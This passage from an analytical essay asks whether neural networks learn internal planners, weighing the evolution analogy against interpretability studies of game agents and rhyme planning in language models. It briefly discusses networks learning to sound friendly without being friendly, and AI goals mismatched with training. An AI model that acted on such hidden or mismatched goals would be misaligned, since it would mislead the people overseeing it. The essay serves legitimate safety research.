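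Rob Bensinger, in *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also denies that the argument is simply that evolution failed, so we will too. His version without evolution is that training for success tends to produce minds with many internal drives that balance out during training, that today's models show signs of such drives, and that developers' fixes don't seem to reach the causes. If this version holds on its own, the case for mismatch doesn't depend on a high r.

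This exchange is about goals, and each side assumes that a powerful AI will have some. MacAskill's list does bear on whether planners arise, because developers choose what training rewards. They may train against a desire for power, but they have good reason to train for planning, because it makes a system more useful. In evolution, nobody chose to reward planning. This difference could make planners more common in networks than in evolution, but it would also make evolution's rate a poorer guide to the rate in networks.

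### How hard each process selects for general algorithms

Evolution and gradient descent differ in ways that matter for whether planners arise. A mutation is random and stays with an animal for life, so selection acts on its combined effect on everything the animal does. Gradient descent instead calculates which parameter changes would have improved the network's output on each training example, and averages these changes over a batch. Evolution may therefore favour algorithms that work in many situations, while gradient descent can improve a network by adding narrow tricks. By one estimate, a neuron in the human cortex fires roughly 240 million times during the 50 years in which a person might reproduce, while a neuron in a language model fires once per training example.

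This would make planners rarer in networks than in evolution, but the difference is smaller than the comparison implies. A language model uses the same parameters for every word of a text, and a batch usually contains many texts. Each update averages over all of them, so a change that helps with one passage and hurts on the others tends to cancel out, while changes that help with many passages add up.

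The argument also implies that the gap should shrink when a model reasons for longer. Models such as OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, learn to write long chains of reasoning before answering. The same neurons then fire many times before training rewards or penalises the result, so a single example becomes a little more like a lifetime. If the original argument is right, this kind of training should produce planners more often than ordinary text prediction does.

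Another reply is that gradient descent might assemble an algorithm whose parts would be useless separately, because it changes a huge number of parameters together. Natural selection usually spreads one genetic change at a time, and each change generally has to be useful by itself. But each gradient descent update still moves the network in a direction that immediately reduces its error, which is in some ways a stricter requirement than evolution's. A single mutation can also have many effects over a lifetime. It isn't clear which process would more easily produce an inner optimizer.

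### Storage, depth and imitation

Yudkowsky and Soares also think the two processes are very different. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another page of their book's online supplement, they write that the information natural selection accumulated had to fit in a genome of about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive junk, and that selection could add only a few bits per generation. Gradient descent can adjust billions or trillions of parameters after every batch. They infer that natural selection favours simple solutions much more strongly than gradient descent does.

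Their main example concerns goals. Our ancestors benefited from seeming friendly, and genes that made them genuinely friendly were simpler than genes that specified how to fake it in every situation. A network has room for an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it could learn to sound friendly in many kinds of situations without being friendly.

Similar reasoning applies to whether planners arise, although Yudkowsky and Soares don't develop it in this way. Search is a compact way to handle many situations, and a system that can store a good response to each one may not need it. In the toy model by Hubinger and colleagues, a larger tuning budget P doesn't change the best amount of search, because P contributes the same amount, P/N, to every option. But the model assumes more tuning always helps. If there are 100 kinds of situation and 10 bits of tuning are enough to perfect the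 response to each, a budget of 1,000 bits covers them all and search adds nothing. Stored responses are a weaker substitute for planning when a system keeps meeting situations unlike those in its training.

Network architecture may also limit planning. Meta's language model Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each with about four operations in sequence, so it can take at most around 500 steps in a row before it produces the next token, a word or piece of a word. Any longer calculation has to go through text the model has already written. Yudkowsky and Soares's "wild guess" is that the models of 2024 were mostly vast collections of shallow patterns with some deeper structures. They credit these models with some ability to imagine and plan, which they compare to a beaver's. They acknowledge that the models of 2025 were harder to call shallow, and that reasoning models can take many more steps by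 building on their own text. The limit is therefore a reason to expect less planning in producing each token, but not less planning by the system as a whole.

On the same page, Yudkowsky and Soares write that evolution would almost certainly not give the same results if it ran again from around the jellyfish stage. They are discussing human values such as love and friendship, and elsewhere in the supplement they argue that the emergence of creatures with strong desires was no fluke. They seem to think a second run could well produce planners again, but with different goals, so the remark doesn't seem to undermine the frequency claim. If they had meant that planners wouldn't evolve again, the human case would be weak evidence even about evolution, and r would hardly matter.

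Networks can also learn to plan by imitating people who plan, whereas evolution had no planners to copy. Mowshowitz suggests that GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, presumably already contained inner optimizers, because predicting what people write involves simulating people who pursue aims. Yudkowsky and Soares warn against inferring too much from imitation, since a system can predict what drunk people will say without getting drunk. Their warning applies well to friendliness and other motives, but planning is harder to imitate without doing it. To predict the next move of a strong chess player in an unfamiliar position, a system has to find a strong move, and one way to do that is to search.

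Of these differences, weaker selection for general algorithms and more room for stored responses would make planners rarer in networks than in evolution, while imitation and deliberate training for long tasks would make them more common. Each is a reason to lower r, because r depends on how closely the two rates are related, regardless of which is higher. A low r therefore means that evolution provides little evidence about how often networks plan, not that they rarely do.

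The value of r should also depend on the kind of training. It should be higher when a network is rewarded for success across many long and varied tasks than when it is trained to predict text, because the first is much closer to selection for general competence. Nobody has measured r in either case. With an r of 0.25 and the log-uniform prior, the human case gives an estimate of 18 percent for networks, and more evidence about evolution alone could not raise it above about 30 percent. Finding planning in one randomly chosen network would raise the estimate to about 62 percent.

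## Weighing the human case against direct studies of trained networks

Researchers can look inside trained networks, and each network they examine is direct evidence about how often training produces internal planners. A few such observations outweigh the human case, which would be our main evidence about learned planners if nobody could look inside a network.

### How quickly direct observations take over

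Suppose Clara leaves humans out and starts from the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1). David accepts full transfer from evolution (r = 1) and counts the human case as one success, which gives him Beta(2, 1). Their estimates start at 50 and 67 percent. If they then examine ten randomly chosen networks and find eight planners, the estimates become

$$\frac{1+8}{2+10}=0.75\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{2+8}{3+10}\approx 0.77.$$

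If they find only two planners, the estimates are 0.25 and 0.31. The gap between the estimates was 17 percentage points at the start, and it falls to 6 points in this case and 2 in the other.

With full transfer, the human case counts for exactly as much as one more network that plans. If Clara's estimate after n networks is m, David's is higher by

$$\frac{1-m}{n+3}.$$

The gap therefore shrinks as researchers examine more networks, and it is widest when few of those networks plan. The table adds a column for weaker transfer.

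| Planners found | Without the human case | With r = 0.25 | With r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No networks examined | 50% | 54% | 67% |
| 0 of 10 | 8% | 9% | 15% |
| 2 of 10 | 25% | 26% | 31% |
| 8 of 10 | 75% | 76% | 77% |
| 20 of 100 | 21% | 21% | 21% |

In the r = 0.25 column, the results from networks also change r, the probability that networks and evolution produce planners at the same rate. Finding eight planners in ten networks raises r to 0.33, because evolution has already produced a planner and a high rate in networks is therefore more likely if the two share a rate. Finding two in ten lowers r to 0.14.

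The human case matters more with a log-uniform prior, at least while nobody has found a network that plans. If ten networks have been studied and none plans, the estimate is 0.8 percent without the human case and 8 percent with full transfer from it. If one of the ten plans, the two estimates are proportionally closer, at 9 and 17 percent.

### A game-playing network that compares routes

The best evidence that a network can learn to plan comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. A careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that learned the game by trial and error. Its designers gave it no model of the rules and no search procedure, though it processed each position three times before moving.

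Bush and colleagues first trained linear probes, simple classifiers meant to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, the probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. They did this far better than similar probes that were given only the board. Together, the predictions formed routes that connected boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and in some examples a blocked route was replaced by a longer one that worked.

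The researchers then changed the agent's plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, and added the probes' vectors to the network's activity so that it represented the long route. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8 percent of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 80.6 percent, compared with about 28 and 4 percent for random vectors of similar size. The agent's plans also improved when the researchers made it stand still for five steps before acting. It began to benefit from this extra time at about the point in training when the probes could detect its plans.

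This is stronger evidence of planning than anyone has for a non-human animal, because researchers could change the plan and see the behaviour change to match. The claim that the agent evaluates its plans has the weakest support, since it depends mostly on selected examples. The result also partly addresses Hubinger and colleagues' worry about whether training can reach a searcher, because in at least one setting gradient descent did so by small improving steps.

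Erik Jenner and colleagues had reported something similar in chess in 2024. They found that the chess network Leela represents future moves and uses them to choose its next one. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) notes that the 2024 study used puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, and argues that learned priors can override Leela's look-ahead. If so, a network could look ahead and still not act on what it finds.

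### Rhymes chosen before the line is written

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic reported evidence of planning in the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it a line of verse ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They broke its internal activity down into features, which tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

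They also injected a feature for a chosen word into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70 percent of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) says they thought that either their tools had missed some plans or the model doesn't always plan.

Four studies from 2026 that looked for the same ability in openly available models got widely different results. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reports the most positive results, from tests on 23 models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers took the average difference in internal activity between lines that rhyme with one sound and lines that rhyme with another, and added it to the model's activity at the end of a poem's first line. This changed the rhyme in all 23 models, though less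 reliably in those that were worst at rhyming.

Maar and colleagues also checked whether the earlier words of the second line led up to its last word. They deleted the first line and the final word, and asked each model to complete what was left. Every model supplied the original rhyme more often than chance. They concluded that planning of this kind is universal.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard. They count a model as planning only if it represents a future word and that representation causes it to write both the word and a suitable lead-up. In one test, models had to continue the phrase "Someone who handles financial records is" by choosing "a" or "an" before writing "accountant". Of five Qwen-3 models, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" when it was needed. Switching off the features for the planned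 word made "an" less likely, so the model was using them.

The same models did much worse with couplets. Hanna and Ameisen could change the rhyme in the larger models by altering features at the end of the first line, but the new second lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the old ones had. The models seemed to represent the rhyming sound without using it to choose the words that came before it.

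Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models from three families. In the largest model of each family, probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break. They then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, 67 percent of the lines switched to the other rhyme, compared with 0 to 7 percent in the other 13 models. Most of those 13 kept taking the rhyme from the last word of the first line, which may amount to looking back at the word they had to match.

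Jacopin's results were negative. When he replaced the activity at the line break in small open models, the rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 when he left the activity alone. Because his models were hundreds of times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, he thinks his results limit where the Anthropic result applies but don't refute it.

The table applies Laplace's rule to each study's count, with and without the human case.

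| Study | Standard for planning a rhyme | Models that met it | Estimate without humans | Estimate with full transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | Changing activity at the end of the first line changes the rhyme, and the second line prepares for it | 23 of 23 | 96% | 96% |
| Ma and Rui | Activity at the line break controls the rhyme | 1 of 14 | 13% | 18% |
| Hanna and Ameisen | The planned rhyme also produces a line that leads up to it | 0 of 5 | 14% | 25% |
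| Jacopin | Activity at the line break controls the rhyme | 0 of 4 | 17% | 29% |

The choice of standard changes the estimate by more than 80 percentage points, while the human case changes it by at most 12. Settling what counts as planning would therefore improve the estimate for networks more than arguing about evolution would. None of the four standards tests whether a model compares several possible endings by their consequences, so none matches the planning threshold used for animals.

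### Limits on unwritten planning

Rhyming requires looking only a few words ahead. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how many steps ahead a model can plan without writing out intermediate steps. They used maps in which several branches of equal length spread out from a centre. The model was given the end point of one branch and had to name the first step towards it. The branches look alike near the centre, so the model had to trace the right one. Training feedback depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

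A tiny network trained from scratch learned to plan three steps ahead. GPT-4o, a much larger model, reached five steps after further training. GPT-5.4 reached seven when the researchers showed it some worked examples and switched off its written reasoning. Models trained on five-step problems could solve problems of up to eight steps, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing.

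So the models could carry out deeper searches than they could discover during training. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small networks learned to look at least 15 steps ahead when their training mixed easy and hard problems. Similarly, digital organisms in Avida evolved the hardest function only if simpler ones also earned rewards. Real training data usually contains problems of every difficulty, so the limit on search depth could be higher in practice. The limit also applies only to planning inside the network. When Xu and colleagues taught models to write out each step, the models solved 20-step problems after just 20 training updates.

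*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) reports a different kind of negative result. Nagar and Tan used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to train three small language models to play tic-tac-toe. The models improved a great deal and found the best move in 27 to 76 percent of positions, depending on the model and set-up. But in the model Nagar and Tan examined most closely, training mainly strengthened features for facts already in the prompt, such as how far the game had progressed. Features for strategic situations, such as having to block a win, stayed weak. When a board was rotated or reflected, the models chose the matching move only about 57 percent of the time.

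These models probably weren't searching, as we would expect from Hubinger and colleagues' argument about tic-tac-toe. The result is good evidence that play can improve without planning, but weak evidence about what happens when training rewards success across many varied tasks.

### Why the studies do not give a clean rate

The Sokoban agent has a related problem because it learned only one game. Its training wasn't selection for general competence, so the clearest success lies outside the class that the frequency claim is about. Language models are closer to that class because they learn from text on almost every subject, but the evidence that they plan is weaker.

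Researchers also tend to study networks that seem likely to plan. Bush and colleagues chose a type of network that earlier work had already found to behave as if it planned, in a game commonly used to study planning. Researchers often study couplets because a good rhyme seems to need forethought. When Ma and Rui tried their probes on ordinary text as a control, the probes predicted the word eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. The Anthropic researchers described their own case studies as existence proofs and a biased sample. As with the human case, successes picked this way show little more than that some networks plan.

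The models are also not independent. Maar and colleagues' 23 models consist of 11 base models, 11 versions of them further trained to follow instructions, and one more. Felsenstein's eight species, which form four pairs of close relatives, have the same structure. All 23 models come from four families, and models from one of these, Qwen-3, appear in all four rhyming studies and in Xu and colleagues' work. If each family counts only once, 23 successes in 23 become four in four. The estimate without humans then falls from 96 to 83 percent, and full transfer from the human case adds about two percentage points instead of a fraction of one.

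Tests of trained networks can overstate planning or miss it. *Before the Choice* (2026) gives three reasons a probe may find a future state in a network: the network computed it on the spot, the network had stored the relevant facts about its environment, or the probe itself learned to reconstruct the answer. Nagar and Tan found a clear case of information that was present in a model but not used. Their probes perfectly separated impossible tic-tac-toe boards from legal ones, yet the models played on the impossible boards as if they were legal. Interventions avoid this mistake but can miss plans. Jacopin looked for features that directly promote a rhyming word, and says most of his tests would have missed a plan stored in some other form.

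A network that plans in one task may not plan in another. Hanna and Ameisen think models acquire planning piecemeal, starting with the cases that are common in their training data. Maar and colleagues found that rhyming and answering questions relied on different parts of the same model. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and in a second type of network, but they say that whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment "remains unanswered".

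To estimate without bias how often training produces inner optimizers, researchers would have to list many separate training runs that rewarded success across varied tasks and draw some at random. They would then have to apply the same test, fixed in advance, to each run and report every negative result.

### Whether poor direct evidence beats a broad analogy

Even with all these flaws, direct evidence may be better than evidence from evolution. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a 2026 essay, argues this with an example about war. Most wars have had fewer than a million casualties, so that is a sensible first guess about the next one. But it would be absurd to conclude from this that a particular war already under way has had fewer than a million, because even unreliable reports from that war are much more informative. The essay argues that the evolution analogy may likewise have been part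 of a reasonable best guess in 2005, but researchers can now test trained systems directly.

The essay is mainly about mismatched goals, and it accepts that evolution shows such a mismatch can happen. In a footnote that bears on the frequency claim, the writer recalls expecting in 2015 that any AI capable of intelligent behaviour would have obvious goals, since the two seem to go together in animals. Later systems could hold an intelligent conversation with little or no goal-directed behaviour. This is a fair warning against generalising from animals, but conversation reveals little about what happens inside a model. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku chose some of its rhymes in advance, which nobody could have told from its verses alone.

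Clara and David's estimates support the essay, since ten networks were enough to make the human case nearly irrelevant. But they drew their networks at random. Studying more networks averages out random errors but doesn't remove the bias from choosing promising ones. The direct evidence we have is therefore weaker than evidence from the same number of randomly drawn networks, although it still seems better than evidence from one lineage linked to networks only by an uncertain r.

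A commenter replied that the essay had the wrong target. In the commenter's view, the real argument is that when an optimizer adjusts a system with many parts until it scores well, we can't tell from the score how the system achieves it, so we can't confidently predict what the system will do in unfamiliar situations. Evolution isn't part of that argument but is one piece of evidence for it, perhaps the central example.

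If the human case only illustrates the commenter's argument, rejecting the analogy doesn't refute the argument. The tic-tac-toe results illustrate it just as well, since the models' scores rose without much sign of the strategic understanding that good play might suggest. But the argument doesn't support the frequency claim, because it is only a warning that a high score might come from planning or from something else, and it leaves open which is more common. The corresponding general argument for planners, that varied tasks reward search, can also be stated without mentioning humans.

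### Systems more capable than any yet studied

The war example also shows how the human case could keep some weight in predictions about future systems. If a network that researchers have already examined is like the war under way, a much more capable future system is like the next war. Even the best studies of today's networks provide only a reference class for that system.

Suppose a future system has a 50 percent chance of sharing a rate with the networks studied so far, a 25 percent chance of sharing evolution's rate, and a 25 percent chance of having a rate of its own. Each rate starts from a uniform prior, and studies have found two planners in ten networks. The estimate for the future system is 37.5 percent without the human case and 41.7 percent with it. If researchers studied another thousand networks like the first ten, the human case would still add about four points, because studying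 them provides no evidence about a system that doesn't resemble them. The probabilities are invented, but similar ones would have the same effect.

Extrapolating from today's networks might narrow this uncertainty, but the trends conflict. Hanna and Ameisen found that larger models planned more. Among the Gemma models that Ma and Rui tested, only the largest used the line break to control its rhyme, but a Llama model more than twice as large did not. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, vastly larger models managed only a few more steps of planning without writing them out.

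The kind of training may matter more than model size. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a language model learning to predict existing text doesn't face the consequences of planning badly. If it predicts "a" before "accountant", its next prediction still starts from the correct "an". A model that learns by reinforcement from text it has written has to continue from its mistakes, so it may be under more pressure to plan. Our ancestors also had to live with their mistakes, so the human case may be more relevant to systems that learn from the results of their own long tasks than to the language models in the rhyming studies, most of which learned mainly by predicting text.
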